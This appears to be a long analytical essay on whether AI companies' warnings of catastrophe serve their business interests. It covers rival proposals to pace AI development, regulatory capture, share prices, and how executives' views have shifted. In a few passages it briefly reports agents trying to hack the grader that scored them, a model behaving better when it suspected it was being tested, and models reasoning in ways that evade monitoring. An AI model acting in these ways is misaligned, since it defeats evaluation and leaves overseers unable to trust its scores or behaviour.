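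Pachocki wants labs to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can better understand and monitor their models. He argues that loss summarises many abilities in one number, and that a lab can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and has three objections to using it as a limit.

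- **It misses what reinforcement learning adds.** GPT-4o and OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.902 to 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, and scores only 137. A limit set between those losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.
- **Companies could game it cheaply.** A lab could change the end of its pretraining, or train on a different objective, so that loss looked worse while the finished product stayed as good. Customers don't pay for low loss. To score badly on an index of finished abilities, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie.
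- **It might make models less safe.** Labs that couldn't improve pretraining would lean harder on reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase points instead of doing what people want.

He would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of finished models' abilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Kaplan wants embedded auditors to check these numbers on models outsiders can't access.

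### What each company would gain

OpenAI's proposal could favour OpenAI because of how models divide text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Claude uses more tokens per word. This lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000 words. One splits them into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.76, and the other into 1,700 tokens. The second model's average would be 0.58, well past Pachocki's danger window, although it predicts the text no better. A limit that ignored this difference would therefore stop Anthropic first. Labs could remove OpenAI's advantage by measuring loss per character on a shared text. Pachocki himself listed comparison between labs as a difficulty.

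His limit would also leave reinforcement learning unrestricted, and OpenAI made nearly all its progress from 2023 to late 2025 that way, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But OpenAI's pretraining has improved rapidly since then, so the limit would now hold the company back in an area where it has become strong.

Anthropic has a reason to resist a cap on pretraining, since its pretraining loss has also fallen steeply in 2026. But an index of finished ability would probably stop Anthropic before OpenAI, at least on the scores Kaplan published. A critic could attribute either choice to self-interest. If OpenAI had proposed the index and Anthropic the pretraining cap, the critic could say that OpenAI wanted to slow the leader on the index and that Anthropic wanted to protect its skill at reinforcement learning.

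Both companies also gave away secrets. Pachocki admitted that publishing the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Such disclosures hurt a company competitively but appeal to investors, who like to hear that its unreleased models are much better than its products. 机器之心 put Anthropic's three "super-strong" internal models in its headline.

Another disclosure offered less commercial benefit. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, revealed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, the threshold at which California's and New York's AI safety laws treat a model as frontier. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵, which would cover more of its own models but could also raise rivals' costs.

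### Whether the arguments need the motive

Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning holds regardless of where he works. The loss figures are OpenAI's, and Pachocki had already conceded that his measure leaves out progress after pretraining. Ivanov tested the idea on open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. With loss held constant, their scores on Epoch's index still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed labs are similar, which Ivanov doubts anyone can assume, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. That is a serious gap in the proposal, but halving the speed would still be a large effect.

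Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) independently support the worry about gaming in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. They also warn that labs would keep discovering better training methods under the cap and could use them all at once when it was lifted. They still favour the proposal as a first standard that others could improve.

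Kaplan's claim about safety depends much more on trusting Anthropic. The company audited four models that had gone through the same later training. Their scores for misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained models got stronger, from 3.19 for the smallest to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67. If strength made no difference, four models would still fall in that order by chance about one time in 24. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and notes that the best-behaved model, Fable 5.2, was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. He also accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor and is a large part of OpenAI's case for a cap. Outside evaluators would need to run the same audit on both companies' models before anyone relied on this argument to reject a cap.

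## How could warning of catastrophe serve the companies that warn?

Critics who think AI executives warn of catastrophe for gain disagree about what the gain is. Some say a frightening product looks powerful. Others say fear brings in rules that rivals can't afford, or draws attention away from harms AI already causes. The argument that "someone careful must build it" may also help a company recruit staff and justify its business. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who is close to the AI safety movement, says the charges of hype, distraction and regulatory capture are all "clearly false".

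He gives three reasons. Researchers outside the companies are just as worried, executives such as Amodei were worried before they had companies, and a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". The first two are evidence that the executives mean what they say, but sincere warnings can still be good for business.

### Danger as advertising

Alexander summarises the hype charge as the idea that an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough for a customer's "business workflow". The charge is more plausible for some dangers than for others. A model that can break into computers can also help a company find the weak points in its own systems, so a warning about cyberattacks also advertises the product. A warning about loss of control instead describes a worse product, one that ignores instructions. Amodei writes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the "grader"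 that scored their work, and he gives that incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. The charge therefore fits his September essay less well than it would fit an announcement about a model's hacking skills.

The warnings haven't frightened investors away. Anthropic's prospectus mentioned existential risk. Its shares still closed 17% above their offer price on 19 November, their first day of trading, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). But investors were buying a fast-growing company, and nobody knows what they would have paid for it without the warnings.

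Garrison Lovely has replied that AI companies no longer need doomsday fears to attract investors, if they ever did. He notes that Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had never worried about the technology. The other technology giants also beat the market, and most of their leaders dismissed the danger. If talk of extinction sold AI, one would expect more of them to have used it. The comparison is imperfect because a young lab may need to stand out in a way that Nvidia doesn't. Lovely himself thinks OpenAI has gained more from the hype than any other company.

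Fear may also lead the public to demand that governments close the labs. Suppose a company's warnings raised its value by 5% but also made it more likely that lawmakers would pass rules wiping out four-fifths of its original value. The warnings would be a bad bet if they raised the chance of such rules by more than about six percentage points. Critics could answer that executives don't expect governments to take them seriously enough to act, and Trump did call the danger a hoax. But his officials had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June. By the end of November, investors were worried that the Democrats' midterm victories would bring tougher restrictions on AI, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). A company that warned of extinction purely for publicity would have taken a considerable risk just before its stock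 market listing.

### Rules that burden rivals

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a pattern in American regulation that he called "bootleggers and Baptists." His example was the ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they disapproved of drinking, and this gave politicians a respectable reason to pass it. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, made money from the ban because it closed the legal shops for a day. The two groups did not have to meet for both to benefit.

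In the AI version, safety campaigners are the Baptists and frontier labs are the bootleggers. The pattern also fits opponents of strict rules on open-weight models, who include academics who value open research and companies that sell chips or advertising. One person can also be both, which is roughly how the political communication scholar Dave Karpf sees Amodei. Even if labs profit from regulation, that doesn't show that the campaigners are wrong about the risks.

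Baptists and bootleggers are easiest to tell apart when they want different rules. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. A bootlegger would prefer this to a ban because it leaves the business intact, but so would someone who sincerely thought a ban impossible or harmful, as Amodei says he does.

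A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts competitors more, so that they charge higher prices, sell less or leave the market. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained this in 1983 and called it "raising rivals' costs". In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal producer accused the miners' union and the large mining companies of conspiring to impose wages that small mines couldn't afford. The large mines relied more on machinery, so high wages hurt them less.

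Suppose a hypothetical safety rule costs every AI developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and 20% for one that earns $100 million. If the small company closed and the large one took over all its sales, the large company's added profit would exceed its cost from the rule as long as it made more than 20 cents on each extra dollar of sales. If it won only half of those sales, it would need to make more than 40 cents.

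This advantage depends on the cost being fixed. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to an essay by Alexander, cites his estimate that safety rules add at most 1% to 2% to training costs. If every developer paid 2%, a lab that spent $1 billion on training would pay $20 million and one that spent $10 million would pay $200,000, so neither would gain an advantage. Real rules probably impose both fixed and proportional costs, since even a start-up with a small model needs a lawyer and a safety plan.

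A rule can also favour a company that already follows it. Karpf argues that Amodei has called for regulation "only of the sort that gives Anthropic a comparative advantage", because it would make everyone adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf would rather see existing regulators use their powers, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. But someone who sincerely believed in a safety practice would also adopt it early and ask others to follow, so the match between Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's practices is weak evidence of his motive.

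Karpf's argument doesn't depend on a bad motive. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, though he won't say the same of Altman or Musk, and he objects to letting any company shape the rules that bind it. The antitrust writer Matt Stoller agrees, and in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) he considers that influence a more immediate danger than the destruction of humanity. Karpf goes further in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), and says that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". That is too strong, because an accident bad enough to close Anthropic would hurt its shareholders as well as everyone else. But Amodei's concerns and interests will sometimes conflict, and Karpf is right that the public shouldn't depend on how he settles the conflict.

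Karpf also objected in September that outside evaluators would lack enforcement power. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf pointed out that banks tolerate supervisors only because the government requires them and can impose large fines. The plan Amodei published in November partly answers this objection. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, says the plan would make testing by the government or licensed outsiders compulsory and let the testers block both a model's release and its training.

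The writer Cory Doctorow suspects that the labs want relief from competition rather than an advantage in it. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), he argues that the American giants would love to stop fighting each other and be protected from China. If two labs each spent $10 billion on a new model and ended up with the same customers as before, each would have been $5 billion better off had they agreed to spend half as much, but neither could safely cut its spending alone. According to an Associated Press report on ABC News, OpenAI representatives have said that the company talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development. But a lab that feared a catastrophe would also need its rivals to stop, so the talks fit either explanation.

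### Which companies the rules would cover

A safety law can spare small companies by applying only above a certain size. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heaviest duties fall only on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and explain how they assessed that risk. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents.

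The company with $100 million of revenue in the example above would therefore be exempt from the main duties even if it trained a frontier model, and most start-ups would be exempt from the law altogether. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but the costs fall mainly on Anthropic itself and its largest competitors. These companies can easily afford them, so a wish to raise rivals' costs is a poor explanation for supporting a law like this.

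Amodei's November framework is less definite. According to Parekh, it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which also sounds as if it would spare small ones, but a law would have to define "near". Trump's adviser David Sacks complained in October that a bill written by Anthropic and circulating in Congress set its threshold at 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he has a professional interest in light rules for start-ups.

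He may still be right about the word "eventually". If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second and costs $3 an hour to rent, then 10²⁵ calculations cost about $8 million and 10²⁶ about $83 million. A well-funded start-up could afford 10²⁵, and more start-ups will be able to as chips improve. But according to Kaplan and McCandlish's disclosure, most of Anthropic's own 2026 models fell below California's computing threshold, so a threshold that high could miss some very capable models. A revenue test like California's would let lawmakers lower the computing threshold without catching small companies.

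Amodei also wants federal law to be a floor, so that states could add stricter rules. That counts somewhat against the charge of capture, since a company that had written lenient national rules would normally want them to override the states'. On the other hand, Anthropic is committing to less than it wants the law to require. It will wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, rather than the recommended 60 to 90. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes this gap as a sign of pressure from investors. Anthropic might also have chosen the shorter period because it can't count on its rivals to wait.

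### Distant threats and present harms

One charge is that AI executives talk about extinction so that governments will neglect the damage AI is already doing. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). He says that AI executives do something radically new by volunteering warnings of a future disaster, and contrasts them with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied them. Experts for Meta and YouTube did the same in a recent court case about addictive design, and the nuclear industry has always played down the risk or scale of accidents.

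His evidence is mostly about timing. Official documents on AI risk from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 didn't mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated an extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed that May, and then praised the industry's voluntary rules. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. But ChatGPT also came out between 2021 and 2023, and it may have changed officials' minds about the risks regardless of what executives said. The EU still passed the Act in 2024, including rules against discrimination and other present harms.

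Kayser-Bril adds that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023, including Musk, kept to it. This is fair criticism of Musk, who was starting an AI company at the time. But the letter asked all labs to stop together, so a signatory who doubted that one lab's pause would help could have carried on without hypocrisy.

The contrast with tobacco can also support the opposite conclusion. Cigarette and nuclear companies played down danger because admitting it was expensive. If self-interested industries usually behave that way, an executive who says their own product might kill everyone probably has motives besides self-interest. To show that the admission benefits the company, Kayser-Bril needs evidence that the distraction works.

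Alexander describes the supposed mechanism as a competition for newspaper space, in which coverage of extinction takes space from coverage of plagiarism or water use. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this in three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. This is good evidence against the charge that warnings of catastrophe distract the public from immediate harms. Legislators might react differently, because they have limited time and a bill on one subject can displace a bill on another.

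The charge that labs warn of catastrophe to escape regulation is also hard to reconcile with the claim that they want rules to burden their rivals, since a company trying to escape regulation wouldn't ask for it. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Both charges could be true if the labs wanted rules about future catastrophes instead of rules about present harms. In that case, the executives who warn most about catastrophe should also be the most opposed to laws on privacy, discrimination or copyright. A critic could check this by comparing the lobbying records of Anthropic and Meta.

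The best example of a neglected harm comes from Shoker, the former OpenAI team leader, who told the Associated Press that military AI systems "are already used to kill people". Near the start of his September essay, Amodei lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, but not armies' use of AI bought from American companies. Labs that sell to governments would find military use an awkward subject. Shoker's point would hold even if nobody planned the omission and the risk of extinction were real.

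The news report adds other subjects the labs might like to avoid, including data centres' environmental effects, mass surveillance and uncontrolled hacking. Hacking doesn't belong on the list, because Amodei based his argument for slowing down on a hacking incident that had already happened, and he expected something much worse within six to twelve months. Critics could reasonably call the threat distant in 2023, but that description fits the 2026 warnings less well.

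In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), the journalist Karl Bode blames the press more than the executives. He says the obsession with doomsday is a misdirection from a "much deadlier reality" in which American regulators no longer function. People who fear an AI catastrophe should find that alarming too, because any rules to prevent one would need working regulators to enforce them.

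### The careful builder

Amodei comes close to conceding that a reputation for caution helps Anthropic. He writes in his November essay that the responsible practices that attract recruits sometimes win over customers and the media too, and that these effects are "very strong". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". The race depends on caution being rewarded, because rivals would have no commercial reason to copy a practice that won Anthropic nothing.

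The reward could be large. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If its reputation persuaded 1,000 people to accept that salary when they would otherwise have wanted 10% more, the company would save $40 million a year. The main benefit is probably attracting scarce researchers who would not otherwise have come at any salary. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this appeal comes from Anthropic's practices and how much from its warnings, but the two support each other, because careful practices matter more to someone who believes the technology is dangerous.

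The argument also helps to justify the business. If somebody will build powerful AI anyway, it is better that careful people do it. Careful developers can influence others only if they are at the frontier, and staying there requires expensive models, which require customers and investors. By this reasoning, almost anything that makes Anthropic bigger also makes the world safer. Amodei acknowledges a "real tension", since a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. For instance, if Anthropic's example cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, but the faster race then added three percentage points, Anthropic would have raised the overall risk to 11%. Nobody knows the true figures, and Anthropic's leaders have an incentive to assume favourable ones.

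Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. That would be a real limit, but outsiders can't hold a company to it unless the company says in advance what evidence would change its mind.

Some of the people best placed to judge Anthropic's caution no longer believe in it. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, and that some of them accuse it of pushing the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic's careful image were mainly a way to attract worried researchers, it would be failing with some of the people it should appeal to most. Their criticism also makes the image harder to maintain, because Anthropic has to meet the standards of people who follow its conduct closely.

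Responding to Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply, Karpf (2026) writes in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that people in the labs really do think their work might end humanity and that the warnings aren't "just marketing hype", though outsiders needn't agree with them. He says nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalists, a movement devoted to clear thinking that has worried about AI for many years. If he is right, people in the labs agree largely because they were drawn from a group that already shared this worry.

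### What share prices show

Amodei published his first essay on Saturday 12 September, and chipmakers' shares fell on Monday, the next trading day. *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026) reports closing losses of 3.3% for Nvidia, 4% for AMD and about 5% for the memory makers Micron and Sandisk. But during the morning Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose by almost 2%, Microsoft by 1.6% and Meta by about 1.4%. In *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, Roytburg (2026) quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who explained that if progress slowed, the big buyers of chips could stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already had.

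Other news besides the essay could have moved share prices. Oil was above $100 a barrel, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that week at 88%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). But these would usually pull most shares down together, so they don't easily explain why chipmakers and their customers moved in opposite directions.

Chipmakers' losses fit the theory that Huang's opposition to a slowdown protects Nvidia. Meta's gain fits the same theory about Zuckerberg less well, because he opposed a slowdown that investors apparently expected to help Meta. Dan Ives, another analyst, suggested that Meta could use the time to catch up. Zuckerberg may have judged Meta's interests differently than investors did in one morning of trading.

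Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in September, so stock prices couldn't show what the warnings had done for them. Altman confirmed that OpenAI would not list until 2027, which one would not expect if he had joined the warnings to help sell shares soon. Anthropic's listing stayed on schedule.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company's shares, which had been trading for six days, rose about 8% that morning, and critics could fairly ask how much of a sacrifice the delay was. The table shows the rise alongside the preceding days. The two closing prices marked "about" are calculated from the later prices and the reported percentage changes.

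| Date | Share price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first close | Just over $97 | 17% above the offer price of $83 |
| 25 November, close | About $82.80 | Just below the offer price |
| 27 November, close | About $91.90 | Up 10.98% |
| 30 November, early trading | $98.85 | Up about 8% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | Up 15.86% |

The shares had therefore gained about $9 on the Friday, before the announcement, and nearly $15 more on the Monday. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) describes Friday as a strong day for technology shares. To isolate an announcement's effect, analysts usually compare the day's change with how much the share normally moves. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days and had jumped 11% on one of them, so nobody could say how much they normally moved.

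Investors also had other reasons to buy on the Monday. The Chinese market report *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (金融界, 2026) links the morning's rise to rumours that Anthropic's November revenue was better than expected. *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that AI shares in general were recovering, and that Alphabet gained 7.35% after a bank praised its latest model. The Korean report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) suggests that the safety measures increased trust in Anthropic, but also that bargain hunters were buying because the price had fallen so far the week before.

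Another possible cause, a rumour, is closer to the charge of hype. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Shares in cybersecurity companies jumped on the Monday, several by 8% to 12%. Five days later Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Some investors may have heard about a danger and bought shares in the company whose model could cause it. If so, investors did treat danger as a sign of power that day, but they were responding to a rumour that Anthropic had not confirmed rather than to Amodei's essay.

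Two days of gains don't establish a lasting benefit, and even if the delay caused the whole rise, that wouldn't show why Amodei chose it. Investors might have liked the caution, or concluded that a company able to wait six weeks must be well ahead of its rivals. To infer a motive, a critic would need evidence that he expected the shares to rise. He had reason to be unsure, since his call for a slowdown in September had coincided with heavy losses for chipmakers, and a lab can lose customers through a delay. If he foresaw the gain, the delay is weaker evidence of sincerity, because it may have cost shareholders nothing.

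There is even less evidence about sales. The Chinese report quotes the analyst Jeff Pu, who expected Anthropic's annualised recurring revenue to grow by about 10% in November from $81 billion at the end of October. The autumn's warnings evidently didn't drive customers away in large numbers, but Anthropic was also releasing better models, which would have raised sales anyway. A fairer test would offer similar business buyers the same model at the same price, show only some of them the company's warnings about catastrophe, and compare how many in each group signed a contract. Amodei's remark that responsible practices sometimes win customers is the closest thing to direct evidence from inside a lab, but it is more about Anthropic's conduct than its predictions of disaster.

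## Do executives' views change when their interests change?

If business interests shape what executives believe about catastrophic risk, their beliefs should change when their interests do. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton have all changed employers or business plans since they first discussed the danger. After those changes, none of them clearly reversed his view of whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Their opinions about how to respond to the risk have changed more, and Altman's opinion of regulation changed as you would expect from OpenAI's interests.

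### How the test works

The test compares what someone said before and after their interests changed. If their view shifts toward the new interest soon afterwards, that suggests strategic statements or motivated reasoning. If the view shifts before the person leaves, the new job can't have caused the shift, and selection is a better explanation, since people tend to leave companies they no longer agree with. If the view stays the same, the old job probably didn't sustain it, unless the new job rewards the same opinion.

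An unchanged view is weaker evidence about whether interests drive someone's views than a changed one, because motivated beliefs change slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people whose interests drive their views have a 40% chance of changing them within a year of starting a new job, and that other people have a 10% chance. If we start out thinking a person is equally likely to be either type, seeing a change should raise our confidence that interests drive their views from 50% to 80%, while seeing no change should lower it only to 40%.

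AI also changed enormously over these years, so an executive's views may have shifted in response to new evidence. One way to check is to compare the executive with someone who followed the same technology but whose interests didn't change. If an executive's estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 20% to 8% after they founded a company, and an academic's fell from 20% to 15% over the same period, shared evidence could explain five points of the executive's drop. The other seven would need another explanation, which might be the company or any other difference between the two people.

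### Amodei before he had a company

On 27 October 2013, Amodei joined a discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. He was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and had no job in the technology industry. He mainly argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher who thought advanced AI would probably end in disaster unless its designers first solved some very hard problems. MIRI (2014) published a summary and a 62-page transcript, which it had edited and partly paraphrased, so it may not give Amodei's exact words.

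Amodei treated the end of the world as a serious subject, but he was one of the sceptics in the discussion. Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy by making them smile and, once it is powerful enough, covers the universe with smiling faces. Amodei found this kind of failure implausible. In MIRI's transcript, he suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs would misunderstand the world too badly to become a threat. He also expected that people could inspect the inner workings of a question-answering AI without too much trouble, and that it would be relatively easy to rally people behind safety, but Yudkowsky disagreed on both points.

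Alexander cites this conversation as evidence that AI leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. He is right about the date and the subject, but in 2013 Amodei was mostly explaining why the danger might be smaller than Yudkowsky thought.

He described his concern in more technical terms in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper he and several colleagues published in June 2016, about a month before he joined OpenAI. It described five ways AI systems could behave dangerously without their designers intending it. One was "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score points without doing the task. OpenAI's agents did something similar ten years later when they tried to hack their grader.

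By July 2017 Amodei was a researcher at OpenAI, then a non-profit that relied on donations, mainly from Elon Musk, Altman and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, an interview for a careers podcast, Wiblin (2017) asked him about the danger from AI. Amodei said he could see no reason in principle why an AI as capable as people couldn't destroy humanity, if its makers handled safety badly enough. He disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this was the likely outcome, and called it a "tail risk" that people should take seriously. He thought there might be a better than even chance that ways to make such AI safe would become clear as it got closer. But he still thought safety work was worth doing, and compared it to installing a fire alarm even though the smoke might turn out to come from a barbecue.

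Amodei told Wiblin that he had no interest in getting rich from such an AI. But he still had interests at stake in 2017, because he was on OpenAI's safety team and Musk, one of the main donors, feared AI. The 2013 conversation is better evidence because he was then a biophysicist and had little to gain from either side of the argument.

In October 2023, when Anthropic was already selling Claude, Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at 10% to 25%, according to Lovely. That estimate covered misuse, conflict and social breakdown as well as loss of control. It implies a 75% to 90% chance that nothing of the kind would happen, which fits what he had said in 2017. He sounded more worried than he had in 2013, but AI had also improved a great deal in those ten years.

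Amodei is therefore very unlikely to have invented the danger to sell Claude. Selection could still explain why his views match his company, because investors and staff chose to back a founder who was already worried. The early statements also don't rule out that he later found reasons to justify building AI. The belief that most helps Anthropic is that a careful company can make powerful AI safe enough to sell. Amodei held a similar belief before he had a company. In addition to his 2013 remarks, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) reports his view that the most valuable safety research also helps solve present-day problems. But he has since concluded that careful developers have the most influence when they lead the race, and his earlier optimism doesn't establish that.

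### Amodei's change of mind about slowing down

Amodei's opinion of a slowdown has changed much more than his opinion of the danger. In 2017 he told Wiblin that he wasn't trying to slow AI progress and might even be speeding it up a little. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go with AI, partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer", and the next month he told an interviewer that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down" (Lovely collected both). Less than two years later he was calling for a slowdown. A critic could point out that Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI when he opposed slowing down, and had reached the front of the race by the time he favoured it.

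The 2017 interview supports a more charitable explanation. Amodei said that some of the hardest safety problems might be impossible to solve until the last couple of years before human-level AI. If so, an early delay would only postpone that work. Someone who believed this would oppose a slowdown while powerful AI was distant and might support one when it was close, whichever company was ahead. In his second essay of 2026, Amodei calls the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", which is at least consistent with that reasoning. The events he cited as his reasons, including the Hugging Face incident in July, also came shortly before he changed his mind.

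However, Amodei himself decides when the treacherous stretch has begun, and he announced its start in the year of Anthropic's stock market listing. If he had said in 2017 which developments would make him favour a slowdown, the sequence of events would be much better evidence.

Amodei's interest in cooperation between labs is older than the business it might now help. Alexander, drawing on a *New Yorker* article, writes that Amodei hired the lawyer Page Hedley as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser in 2017. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO to prevent a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, couldn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money and win. If Hedley's memory is accurate, one of the company's leaders saw no commercial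 advantage in the plan. Brockman's view seems to have changed since then. In November 2026, he and Altman asked every frontier lab to accept shared limits.

### Altman, from 2015 to 2026

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. His blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015) explains why people should fear superhuman AI. He wrote that such a system might wipe people out without being evil, while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He had learned as a student that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted. He thought such AI was probably still some way off, but called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to dismiss the danger for that reason.

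The table sets his later statements beside OpenAI's circumstances. Those from January 2023, November 2023 and December 2024 come from Lovely's collection.

| Date | Altman's position | OpenAI's circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | The worst case is "lights out for all of us" | ChatGPT has just become a success |
| 16 May 2023 | An agency should license the most powerful systems | Early leader in the chatbot market |
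| 30 May 2023 | AI poses a risk of extinction | The same |
| November 2023 | Humanity will probably not go extinct; current models need no heavy regulation | Days before the board dismissed him |
| December 2024 | Human-level AI will matter less than people expect | Seeking a better contract with Microsoft |
| May 2025 | Requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" | More than 500 million weekly users; building a huge data centre in Texas |
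| June 2026 | Congress should fund testing but not require approval | Preparing much more capable models |
| Early September 2026 | "Doomerism" and "blind optimism" are both bad | About to release Astra, weeks after the Hugging Face incident |
| 30 November 2026 | Better never to build superintelligence than to lose control | Listing postponed until 2027 |

Altman was warning about AI before OpenAI existed, so he didn't invent the warnings to promote its products, and he was still giving them after ChatGPT made the company famous. In June 2015, while helping to set up the lab, he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". The remark sounds like a joke, but he evidently saw no contradiction between expecting a disaster and investing in its causes.

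Altman did later change his tone, but commentators sometimes exaggerate how much. Lovely argues that Altman played down extinction as OpenAI came closer to making a profit, and notes that he didn't mention it when senators asked about his worst fears in May 2023. Two weeks after that hearing, however, Altman signed a public warning about extinction (Bove 2023, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn that A.I. poses a ‘risk of extinction’*). The clearest softening began that November and continued through 2024, when he published an essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" in which the only risk he named was to jobs.

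### Licensing and its reversal

Altman's opinion of regulation has changed the most. In 2023 he asked senators for an American or global agency that could license the most powerful AI systems and "take that license away", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). He called this agency his "number one" recommendation. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* describes his testimony two years later as a striking reversal.

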